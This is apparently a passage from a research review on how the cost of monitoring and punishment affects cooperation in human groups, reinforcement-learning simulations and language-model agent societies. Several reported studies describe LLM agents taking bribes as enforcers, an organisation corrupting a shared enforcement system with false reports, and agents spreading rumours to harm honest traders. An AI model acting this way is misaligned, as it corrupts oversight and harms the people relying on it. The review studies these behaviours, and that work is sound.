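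### How to tell a step from a slope

An experiment could test for a sudden collapse in cooperation by raising the cost of oversight in small steps and then lowering it again within the same groups. It would need to report how cooperation changed in each group as well as the average. Some groups should start at a high cost and move down first. Others should play at a constant cost, because contributions to public goods often decline over time even when nothing changes.

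Each group in such an experiment would play 210 rounds, ten at each of the eleven costs on the way up and the ten on the way down. Nikiforakis and Normann's ten-round sessions lasted about 50 minutes, including instructions, so 210 rounds at that pace would take more than 17 hours.

Shortening the time at each cost could falsely suggest hysteresis. If people take several rounds to adjust, contributions will lag behind the cost both as it rises and as it falls. Researchers could check for this by changing the cost at two speeds. A gap caused by slow adjustment should shrink when the cost changes more slowly, whereas a gap between two critical costs should remain.

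A cheaper test would use a single intermediate price of punishment. Nikiforakis and Normann's price of 0.5 is a natural candidate because some groups cooperated fully at that price and others hardly at all. Researchers could give half the groups a period of cheap punishment to build up cooperation, and start the other half without punishment so that contributions declined. All groups would then play at a price of 0.5 for at least 20 more rounds.

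If differences between members explain which groups succeed, groups that start with high cooperation and groups that start with low cooperation should end with a similar mix of successes and failures. Under bistability, most groups should stay near the level where they started. If nine in ten of the high-starting groups ended with high cooperation, compared with one in ten of the low-starting groups, ten groups of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. A lasting difference would show that a group's history affects its outcome, but researchers would still need to vary the cost to find where cooperation fails and where it returns.

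## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

An experiment that raised and then lowered the cost of oversight within one group of people would take more than 17 hours, but simulated learners can play millions of rounds. In one such simulation, with 10,000 agents on a grid, cooperation collapsed at one cost of punishing and returned only at a lower cost. In other simulations cooperation declined gradually, though most of them varied something other than the cost of oversight.

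### How a Q-learner updates

A Q-learner stores a number for each action it can take in each situation it can recognise. The number estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and an agent estimates the value of cooperating at 30. It cooperates, earns 4 and stays in the same situation, where its highest estimate for any action is still 30. The new value from this experience is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 30 to 31, to 30.1.

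Under standard conditions, a Q-learner in an unchanging environment eventually finds the best actions. This guarantee fails when the environment consists of other learners. If two neighbours start defecting, cooperating earns less, and the agent's estimate takes many rounds to catch up. Its response then changes what the neighbours earn. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) points out that four cooperating neighbours can indicate stable cooperation at one stage of training and a passing accident at another, and an agent that sees only the latest actions can't tell which.

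### Varying the cost of punishment on a grid

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed Q-learners on a 100 by 100 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. Each agent sees how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, cooperated. All agents have a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, and choose at random 1% of the time.

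In each round, a cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing every defector next to it. Each punishment takes a penalty b from the defector and costs the punisher k, so k is a per-violation cost. Zhao and colleagues varied b and k.

| Held fixed | Varied | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | Cost rises | Continuous decline |
| Penalty between 0.6 and 1 | Cost rises | Sudden drop to almost zero |
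| Low cost | Penalty rises | Continuous increase |
| Cost of 0.4 | Penalty rises | Almost zero up to 0.62, high from 0.63 |

At a cost of 0.4, cooperation started near 50% and at first declined at every penalty shown. With a penalty of 0.62 it kept falling to zero, but with a penalty of 0.63 it began to rise again. An observer who stopped watching during the decline could not have told which runs would recover.

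The payoffs suggest why only strong penalties produce a jump. If an agent has j cooperating neighbours and adds up its payoffs from all four, cooperating instead of defecting changes its expected payoff in that round by

0.2(b + k)j − 0.4 − 0.8k

As in the minimal model, the strength of the feedback is proportional to b + k. With four cooperating neighbours, the cost k cancels out, and cooperating rather than defecting changes an agent's single-round payoff by 0.8b − 0.4. Cooperating therefore gives the higher payoff only if the penalty b exceeds 0.5, which separates the gradual case at 0.2 from the abrupt cases at 0.6 and above. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 47% of the agents cooperated even without punishment, when defecting always gives the higher single-round payoff.

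Punishment can also lead to less cooperation than no punishment. When punishing was costly and the penalty was weak, cooperation fell from that 47% to almost zero. Cooperators in this model must punish, so they can avoid the cost only by defecting. Agents who could choose might instead become second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, which would preserve some cooperation for a while.

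At a penalty of 1, Zhao and colleagues raised the cost from zero to 1 and lowered it again, and cooperation followed different paths in the two directions. Two runs at a cost of 0.525 could also end in opposite states, which supports bistability. The gap between the paths may be wider than it would be with longer runs. Each simulation ran for at least 10 million steps before measurement, but in a separate test at a cost of 0.5, a block of cooperators was still spreading between 10 and 40 million steps.

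### How cooperative clusters grow

When the penalty is 1 and the cost is 0.2, cooperators increase from the beginning. When the cost is 0.525, most cooperators disappear at first, leaving a few small clusters. In some runs these clusters grow, merge and take over the grid, while in others they vanish. Physicists call this process nucleation. Droplets form similarly in a cooling vapour, where small ones tend to evaporate and large ones tend to grow.

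At the start of a successful run, the agents' estimates show no clear preference between cooperating and defecting. The agents then learn to defect in every situation, which explains the early decline in cooperation. Later, on average, they prefer to cooperate when at least two of the five agents in the neighbourhood cooperate, and to defect otherwise.

This rule lets a compact cluster expand. A defector next to a straight edge of the cluster has one cooperating neighbour, so it keeps defecting. If it cooperates once by chance, its neighbourhood contains two cooperators, including itself, and it prefers to keep cooperating. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours each, so they switch too, and cooperation spreads along the whole edge. A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors is the only cooperator in its neighbourhood, so it soon returns to defecting.

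The rule also shows that the agents look ahead. With two cooperating neighbours, a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, cooperating earns 0.21 less than defecting in that round. Cooperating can still be the better choice if it keeps the neighbours cooperating in later rounds.

Recovery from a collapse therefore depends on whether a large enough cluster forms. A bigger grid has more places for one to form, so the cost at which cooperation returns may depend on population size.

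### A cost sweep with neural networks

The agents on the grid each learn only twelve numbers, one for each of two actions in six situations. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) varied the cost of punishing for agents that use neural networks. In their public goods game, five agents can each contribute one unit, and the total is tripled and shared equally. The agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward to expect. Another network learns which actions by others reduce the agent's own reward, and a fixed rule then determines when and how severely to punish those actions.

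Tang and colleagues varied the penalty and the cost of imposing it from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1. With a penalty of at least 0.3, the agents reached full cooperation at every cost. With a penalty of 0.2, they reached it at costs up to 0.4, but cooperation failed at costs of 0.5 and above.

Their theory doesn't predict this failure. Contributing one unit returns 0.6, for a net loss of 0.4, but spares the agent penalties from four others. Contributing should therefore be the better choice whenever each penalty exceeds 0.1. An agent spends the same amount on punishing others whether or not it contributes, so this spending doesn't affect the comparison.

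Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost interferes with learning when the penalty is too small to deter defection. The payoffs make this plausible. At a penalty of 0.2, contributing raises an agent's payoff by 0.4, while fully punishing four defectors at a cost of 0.5 each lowers it by 2. The agent has to detect a small effect of its own behaviour among larger losses caused by others.

Cooperation fails between 0.4 and 0.5, but the steps are too coarse to show whether it drops suddenly or declines steeply. The researchers also trained agents from scratch at each setting, so they tested whether cooperation develops, not whether a population that already cooperates would stop as costs rose.

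These agents also don't decide whether punishing is worth its cost. The rule makes them punish less often when earlier punishment has failed to reduce defection, but not when punishing costs more. Tang and colleagues tested several standard learning methods in four more complex games where punishment was an ordinary action, and most of the methods failed to learn to use it effectively. A sweep in which agents could choose to stop punishing might therefore find a lower critical cost.

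### Declines without an oversight cost

Weng and Lee found a smoother pattern in a larger deep-learning system. They trained 900 agents on a grid through a single shared network, so each agent's experience affected how all the others behaved. They varied how much the agents explored during training and the harshness of the prisoner's dilemma, D. A cooperator facing a defector lost D, and the defector earned D more than it would have from mutual cooperation.

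The loss D resembles a per-violation cost. A cooperator facing a defector on Zhao and colleagues' grid similarly loses 0.1 + 0.2k on average. But Weng and Lee raised the temptation to defect by the same amount as D, and their model contains no monitoring or punishment, so they did not vary oversight cost itself.

Cooperation declined as exploration or harshness increased, and Weng and Lee describe the transition as continuous. But their figures average 30 runs, which can hide jumps in individual runs. The decline had nearly the same shape on grids of 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents, so it was probably not caused by a small population.

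Networks that had explored more in training cooperated less when tested, even though Weng and Lee tested every network at the same low level of exploration. This resembles a result in the game studied by Leonardos and Piliouras, where temporary exploration left agents in a worse equilibrium. The networks stopped learning before the test, so it is unclear whether they would have recovered with further training.

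In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) removed actions from one player halfway through training. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, a player who could no longer bet, and so had no choices left, went from losing about 0.04 a hand to losing 0.93. A player whose one remaining choice was whether to call or fold after an opponent's bet lost only 0.07. The collapse took about four hands on average, and when Kujur restored the missing actions, the player recovered just as quickly.

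In games where the players shared interests, performance worsened but did not collapse. When two agents had to match a target, restricting one to a single action lowered the team's score from 1.57 to 1.44. In a negotiation game, forcing one player to always make the same offer also worsened the outcome, but allowing three different offers reversed the damage. The other player has less reason to exploit the restriction when both gain from agreement.

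Kujur did not vary any oversight cost. Losing an action resembles a cost increase so large that agents can no longer check or punish. Kujur also compared only a few levels of restriction, and we can infer little from these about what happens between them. The milder losses in cooperative games are therefore weak evidence for a gradual decline as costs rise.

### Trade with losses in transit

*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a trading game in which two agents each produce two goods. Each agent can make H units of one good or one unit of the other, and they are better at making different goods, so they gain by specialising and trading. A fraction c of everything they send is lost. This loss resembles a participation fee more than an oversight cost, because it makes exchange less valuable without revealing or punishing cheating.

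An agent working alone earns P = √H/2 a round, while one that specialises and trades earns R = H√(1 − c)/2. If T is the most an agent can earn by cheating once, after which trade ends for good, cooperation is worthwhile when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here δ is the weight given to the next round, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends. Hao and colleagues used three fixed combinations of H, δ and c instead of varying c on its own. We can still use their condition to find the critical loss in each case, assuming a cheat can divide its production freely between the goods.

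| H | δ | Loss used | Loss above which cheating pays | Loss above which trade is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 15% | 72% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 2.2 | 0.64 | 20% | 23% | 55% |

In the last case, cooperation fails at a loss of 23%, although trading would still earn each agent about 30% more than working alone. This matches the effect of a participation fee on repeated exchange.

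Hao and colleagues then continued training agents that had already learned to trade. In some runs they multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the condition for cooperation unchanged. In the usual actor-critic design, the actor and critic share part of a network, so corrections to the critic's estimates also change how the actor behaves. With this design, cooperation broke down in 2 of 60 runs when rewards were a quarter of their normal size, in 30 at normal size and in all 60 at four times normal size. When the researchers stopped the critic's corrections from reaching the shared layers, cooperation broke down in only 4 of 60 runs with the largest rewards.

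The logit model predicts the opposite, since larger payoffs make noise less important. Breakdowns also did not depend much on how close the agents were to their critical loss. Across all reward sizes, the usual design failed in 45 of 100 runs in the case only three percentage points below its critical loss, and in 60 of 100 in the case with the widest margin. A payoff calculation can therefore show that cooperation is worthwhile without showing that continued training will preserve it.

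### Irreversible collapse in a stag hunt

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study a stag hunt in which each agent earns 5 if both cooperate. An agent that plays safe earns 2 regardless, and one that cooperates alone loses 5. Cooperating pays only if the partner is at least 70% likely to cooperate, a threshold that comes from

(2 − (−5))/(5 − (−5)) = 0.7

According to one of their propositions, if an agent starts slightly above the threshold while its partner explores, the agent's margin shrinks exponentially, and once the agent falls below the threshold, it stops cooperating for good.

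The formula alone does not establish a collapse, because a margin that shrinks exponentially approaches zero but never becomes negative. Some further disturbance has to push the agent past zero. The collapse is irreversible only while the partner's cooperation stays below 70%, since above that level cooperating would be worthwhile again. In simulations by Ganguly and colleagues, agents that maximised their average reward still cooperated more than 90% of the time under the heaviest partner noise.

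Ganguly and colleagues varied the partner's noise and the agents' attitude to risk, but not the cost of oversight. If their game included a monitoring cost m that only cooperators bore, the threshold would become (7 + m)/10. It would rise from 70% to 80% at m = 1 and reach 100% at m = 3, where even mutual cooperation would earn no more than playing safe.

The threshold also depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Agents that dislike variable rewards need a more reliable partner before they cooperate, because cooperating has a variable payoff and the safe option has a fixed one. Training agents to be cautious could therefore lower the monitoring cost at which they stop cooperating.

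### Learning settings that affect breakdown

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that cooperation tends to be strongest when agents weigh past experience heavily and care about future rewards. In one public goods study they review, cooperation rose in two abrupt steps as the return on contributions increased. Far-sighted agents that explored little were more likely to reciprocate cooperation, which helped produce the first step. The study did not vary the cost of oversight.

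Exploration lowered cooperation in Weng and Lee's shared network but helped it survive higher checking costs in Bashir and colleagues' model. In Kujur's poker game, neither exploration nor the learning rate mattered much once a player had no choices left. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3 produced almost identical losses, and raising exploration from 5% to 30% reduced the loss only from about 0.98 to 0.85.

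Cooperation also depends on what agents can observe. Weng and Lee made it much less sensitive to exploration by giving the shared network information about both how much the agents were exploring and how far training had progressed. Either piece of information alone helped only at some levels of exploration.

Even the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can determine whether agents keep cooperating. Hao and colleagues' trading agents often stopped cooperating when trained with Adam, a common optimiser, but never did with a simpler one. In a second game, where agents had to keep a shared river clean, every run with Adam failed, even without a critic. With the simpler optimiser, only the usual actor-critic design failed, and only at the largest reward size. A critical cost measured with one training setup may therefore not hold for another, even if the payoffs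 are identical.

Large-scale deep-learning research has hardly tested the effect of monitoring costs. Zhao and colleagues varied the cost of punishment for 10,000 agents that did not use neural networks. Tang and colleagues used neural networks but varied the cost with only five agents. Both studies varied a per-violation cost rather than a standing cost. Weng and Lee's 900 agents shared a neural network but could not monitor or punish one another.

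## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have tested language models in many of the games used to study people and simulated learners, but nearly always at a single cost of oversight, so none of these experiments can show whether cooperation breaks down sharply as that cost rises. They do show which forms of oversight the models use well and who bears the cost.

### Paying to punish or reward

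In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, and then contributed some of its 20 tokens. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. For each token they spent, members of the sanctioning group could then take three tokens from another member or give another member one.

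| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
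| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The top four are standard models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero during the game, while o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting. In its single run, o3-mini at high effort earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone.

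Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tripled the price of removing a token, from 0.33 to 1, in two ways. Llama's average contribution stayed between 18.5 and 18.8 tokens, whereas the same rise cut contributions by more than half in Nikiforakis and Normann's human groups. Llama agents punished only about once for every 17 rewards, so the higher price had little effect on them. o1-mini contributed 6.1 tokens in one version and 3.3 in the other. These were single runs, and a variation that made contributing more profitable lowered o1-mini's contributions to 1.4, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

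Punishment has had mixed effects on newer models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions did not change never punished. This doesn't establish that punishment caused the decline, since falling contributions also give agents more to punish.

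Punishment worked much better in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes models trained on collective rewards. With a punishment stage, the smaller model contributed 94–97% of its endowment throughout training. Without one, contributions reached 81% after 100 training steps, so a test at that point would have suggested that punishment added little. Contributions then fell to 31% by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200.

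### A sanction stage that lowered contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family, in groups of four over ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and each token it contributed gave every group member 0.4 tokens. In some games, agents could then spend one token to remove three from another member. The targeting column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

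| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without sanctions | Final contribution with sanctions | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Agents contributed less with sanctions at every model size, whereas in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. At three sizes, agents punished higher contributors more. At two of these sizes they did so in the first round, so retaliation cannot explain it. Punishing high contributors does not fully explain the lower contributions either, because the largest fall occurred at 3 billion parameters, where punishment was unrelated to contributions.

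The largest model punished low contributors, as people usually do. If Teo's measure counts punishments that each remove three tokens, each extra token an agent contributed reduced its fines by about 0.75 tokens. That is more than the 0.6 tokens the agent lost by contributing it, so contributing more should have left agents better off. The agents still did not contribute more, so the punishments used up tokens without deterring low contributions. This fits Teo's broader finding that these models do not revise their play as a game unfolds.

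Teo also tested four names for the sanction ("deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment") at four model sizes. Contributions ended lower with sanctions than without them in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model with "fee", which ended at 16.0 tokens, compared with 15.6 without sanctions. Teo concludes that the economic cost of the sanction, rather than its name, lowered cooperation. However, the sanction cost the same in every version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the cost from that of adding a second stage to the game.

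### Mechanisms without a fee

Other mechanisms do not require agents to pay for punishment. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes CoopEval, a benchmark in which six language models played each other and made more than 50,000 decisions. It compares four kinds of mechanism:

- Repetition: the same agents meet again and can respond to past behaviour.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners but see records of their past interactions. A longer version also traces the records of those partners' former partners.
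- Mediation: agents can let a mediator act for them, and its choice depends on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

The scores below are averages over four social dilemmas, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for the cooperative outcome. The last column gives the running cost, as a share of the gain from full cooperation, that would cancel each mechanism's average benefit. This is the mechanism's score minus the score without a mechanism, assuming that agents would behave the same way if they had to pay the cost.

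| Mechanism | Score | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.23 | 16% |
| Reputation, shorter records | 0.32 | 25% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 52% |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 62% |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 73% |

Tewolde and co-authors prove that all four kinds of mechanism can support cooperation among self-interested agents, so the differences come from how well the models used these particular versions. They suggest that contracts make the new incentives explicit, whereas reputation requires agents to interpret a history. The longer records may just have added clutter.

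The researchers also applied replicator dynamics to the mix of models. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. It rose above 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. A mechanism that seems too burdensome for a new population could become worthwhile later, if the population survives long enough to adapt.

### What enforcement cost in a marketplace

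Contracts did much worse when agents had to arrange them trade by trade. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 traders running DeepSeek-V3 for 200 rounds. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two, but a trading partner could take its goods and deliver nothing. They added scripted cheats at rounds 51, 101 and 151, until cheats made up 47% of the market. Utility in the table is the total over the rounds, averaged across honest agents.

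| Mechanism | Cost and who pays | Utility, rounds 1–50 | Utility, all 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | No fee | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choosing new trading partners | No fee | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Offenders pay fines of 2 to 6 | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No fee | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks one pays its partner 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | No fee | 283 | 1,105 |
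| Court | Accusers pay 1 to file, guilty agents pay 5 | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Punishers pay 1 to remove 3 | 189 | 685 |

The market with sanctions did much worse than the one with messages only, even in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to second-order free riding, but if agents had merely refused to punish, the two markets should have performed about equally well. Sanctions must therefore have destroyed value or discouraged trade, unless the difference was due to chance, which is a real possibility because each condition had only one run.

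The contract system required agents to propose, review, sign and carry out each contract. Agents completed 78% fewer trades than with messages only and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Utility was only about 7% lower, so the average trade must have been more valuable. In CoopEval, by contrast, agents proposed contracts and voted to select a single one. Making a contract is more likely to be worth the effort if it covers many interactions.

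With messages only, utility per 50 rounds fell gradually from 318 to 283 as the share of cheats rose from zero to 47%. This result shows the effect of adding cheats, not of raising the cost of oversight. Ng and Shen also tested whether other language-model agents could break the mediated market. The most effective attack combined unverifiable rumours with tempting trade offers designed to waste honest agents' time, but it lowered their utility by only 13%.

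### Paying for commitments

An organiser can pay agents to stay in an arrangement, but the payments may weaken it. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in simulated bank runs, loan renewals and crowdfunding. In the bank runs, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in, but it failed in 77% of the simulations without a mechanism.

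The researchers tried paid promises not to withdraw, unpaid agreements organised by the bank, and coalitions organised by the depositors. Coalitions lowered the failure rate to 26%. Across all three financial settings, paid promises raised the participants' average payoff from 0.40 to 0.69 on a normalised scale, but left the organiser's payoff at about 0.35. Under the two unpaid arrangements, the organiser's payoff rose to 0.62 and 0.67.

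In the bank run, promised payments counted as debts, and the bank failed if its assets could not cover both these debts and its deposits. Paying for commitments therefore discouraged withdrawals but also brought the bank closer to insolvency. Coalitions did best in bank runs and crowdfunding, while unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did best in loan renewals. In the successful arrangements, many agents committed early, before withdrawals could trigger more withdrawals.

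### Enforcing rules in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared preventing crimes with punishing them afterwards. Ten agents running a Grok model lived in a simulated town, usually for three days with one turn an hour. They could work, talk, vote and commit crimes such as theft and arson. The study's four experiments comprised 79 main runs. The second gave these totals over five runs of each condition:

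| Condition | Crimes | Crimes excluding the main offender | Crimes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 |
| Punishment, certain proof from signed records | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Software blocks crimes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent committed about 90% of the crimes in this experiment. It was instructed to create conflict, and punishment did not change its behaviour. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, and fewer still when proof was certain. The overall totals don't show this difference.

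An agent that reported a crime had to go to the police station and risked revenge. After proven reports, offenders committed 28 crimes against the agents that had reported them when proof was uncertain, and 33 when it was certain. Agents therefore had reason to leave reporting to others, as second-order free riders do with punishment. In the third experiment, agents could report from anywhere. There, 92% of reports were proven with signed records and 42% without them, but punished agents still behaved as before. Half of their next crimes came within about an hour of the punishment.

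The first experiment looked for a threshold in the number of crimes the software allowed rather than in the cost of enforcement. The limits were 1, 10, 30 and 100 times a level based on Australian crime rates. The town remained stable in two of three runs at each of the three lower limits and in one of three at the highest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found no threshold. Most of the unstable towns failed because agents ran out of energy, so the test measured the town's economy more than its tolerance for crime.

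In the fourth experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations. When one organisation hosted the enforcement system honestly, there were no crimes. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against others. A shared record that every organisation checked independently prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in ten runs. This protection requires every organisation to keep repeating the same checks, but the agents did not have to supply the resources for this work. The researchers designed the record system themselves, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

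### Leaders who accept bribes

Enforcement can also fail when agents pay the enforcer instead of following the rules. Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games with groups of five agents, using GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, agents received ten points and could contribute to a common pool. One agent, the leader, could fine the others without losing points itself, but every point it took in fines was lost to the group. In some games, members could also offer the leader private payments.

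GPT-5.6 Luna leaders told only to maximise their own payoff fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if the free rider offered no bribe and 1.8 points if the free rider offered one. Withholding all ten points gained a member 3, 5 or 7 points, depending on the return from the pool. At all three returns, the average fine was therefore high enough to deter free riders who offered no bribe but too low to deter those who did. Leaders told to put group earnings first were still more lenient towards free riders who offered a bribe.

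The researchers then made one member contribute nothing and offer the leader one point every round. In half of these games, everyone could see past contributions, bribes and fines. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this disclosure increased the loss in group earnings from 15–19% to 20–26%. With disclosure, the other members also contributed 36–60% less, possibly because they could see the free rider bribing the leader to avoid fines.

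Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered bribes, and its leaders did not favour those who did, but group earnings still fell by 18–24% with disclosure. Much of the problem was poorly judged punishment, which took points from the group without restoring enough cooperation. Baltaji and Varshney tested two limits on the leader's fines and three returns from the pool, but never charged the leader for fining anyone.

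### Agents that write their own rules

Agents may not choose costly enforcement even when it would help them. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), six agents running GPT-OSS-120B proposed and voted on rules in three games. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed paying to punish each other. They proposed penalties for low contributions but didn't specify who would enforce them.

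In a 40-turn public goods game, agents followed either their own rules or rules found by an automated search outside the game. The search's rules required agents to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing anyone who did not. These rules scored 0.47 on a stability measure that combined productivity, survival and low conflict, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules. When the researchers changed the game so that each contributed token shrank to 0.75 tokens, the search's rules scored 0.48 and the agents' own rules scored 0.54. Agents following the search's rules were now spending tokens to enforce contributions that destroyed value.

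In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents more power over their rules. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to avoid starvation. They could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per model in each condition.

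| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining to just below need | 32.5 at the end | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declining far below need | 28 at the end | 0% | 2.5% |

A group survived if it lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, though it could expel members. Under abundance, laws raised the survival rate by 22.5 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It disappeared under both kinds of scarcity.

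Three levels of scarcity are too few to show whether the steep fall in survival is a sharp breakdown. Much of the fall follows from arithmetic, because five agents need 35 fish a round to survive. An oversight fee would raise that requirement. If each agent in the abundant fishery also had to give up three fish a round, the group would need the entire sustainable catch of 50, and any higher fee would eventually cause starvation or exhaust the stock.

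In the worst fishery, agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom approved it. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later. Starting with 100 fish in a common treasury raised the share of groups that survived from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members. Savings made before a crisis can therefore spare a group from deciding which member will bear the loss.

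### How trust changes the amount of checking

Agents in Chen's escape game bought more or fewer checks depending on their scripted teammate's record, although the price of a check never changed. The other three agents ran the same model, and each sequence lasted up to eleven games. The table compares agents that had no memory of earlier games with agents whose scripted teammate was either always right or wrong only in the first game.

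| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

A single early mistake by a teammate eliminated the reduction in checking that trust had produced in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not change how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks a game instead of 1.3. Models also differed in whom they checked. After an early mistake, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate responsible, compared with 7% without memory. The two Claude models spread their checks across the whole team, including reliable teammates.

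Trust took longer to recover than to form, and the timing of mistakes mattered more than their number. After two mistakes in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate, compared with 24% when the same two mistakes were far apart. Two teams with the same cost of oversight could therefore check very different amounts because of their histories. This resembles hysteresis, but checking was still declining in the later games, so the difference might have disappeared in a longer experiment.

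### The prices tested

| Experiment | Agents and length | Prices of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sanctioning group | 7 agents, 15 rounds | 0.33 and 1 token per token removed |
| Qwen 2.5 sanction stage | 4 agents, 10 rounds | 0.33 tokens per token removed |
| CoopEval | 6 models, several games | No fee |
| Marketplace | 18 agents, 200 rounds | One set of charges per mechanism |
| Bank runs, loans and crowdfunding | 8 or 15 participants, 7 to 12 rounds | Paid or unpaid commitments |
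| Simulated town | 10 agents, usually 72 turns | No fee, with or without a trip to report |
| Bribed leaders | 5 agents, 15 rounds | No charge for fining |
| Self-written rules | 6 agents, 40 turns (public goods) | 0.33 tokens per token removed |
| Fishery | 5 agents, up to 12 rounds | No fee |
| Escape game | 4 agents, up to 11 games | One coin per check |

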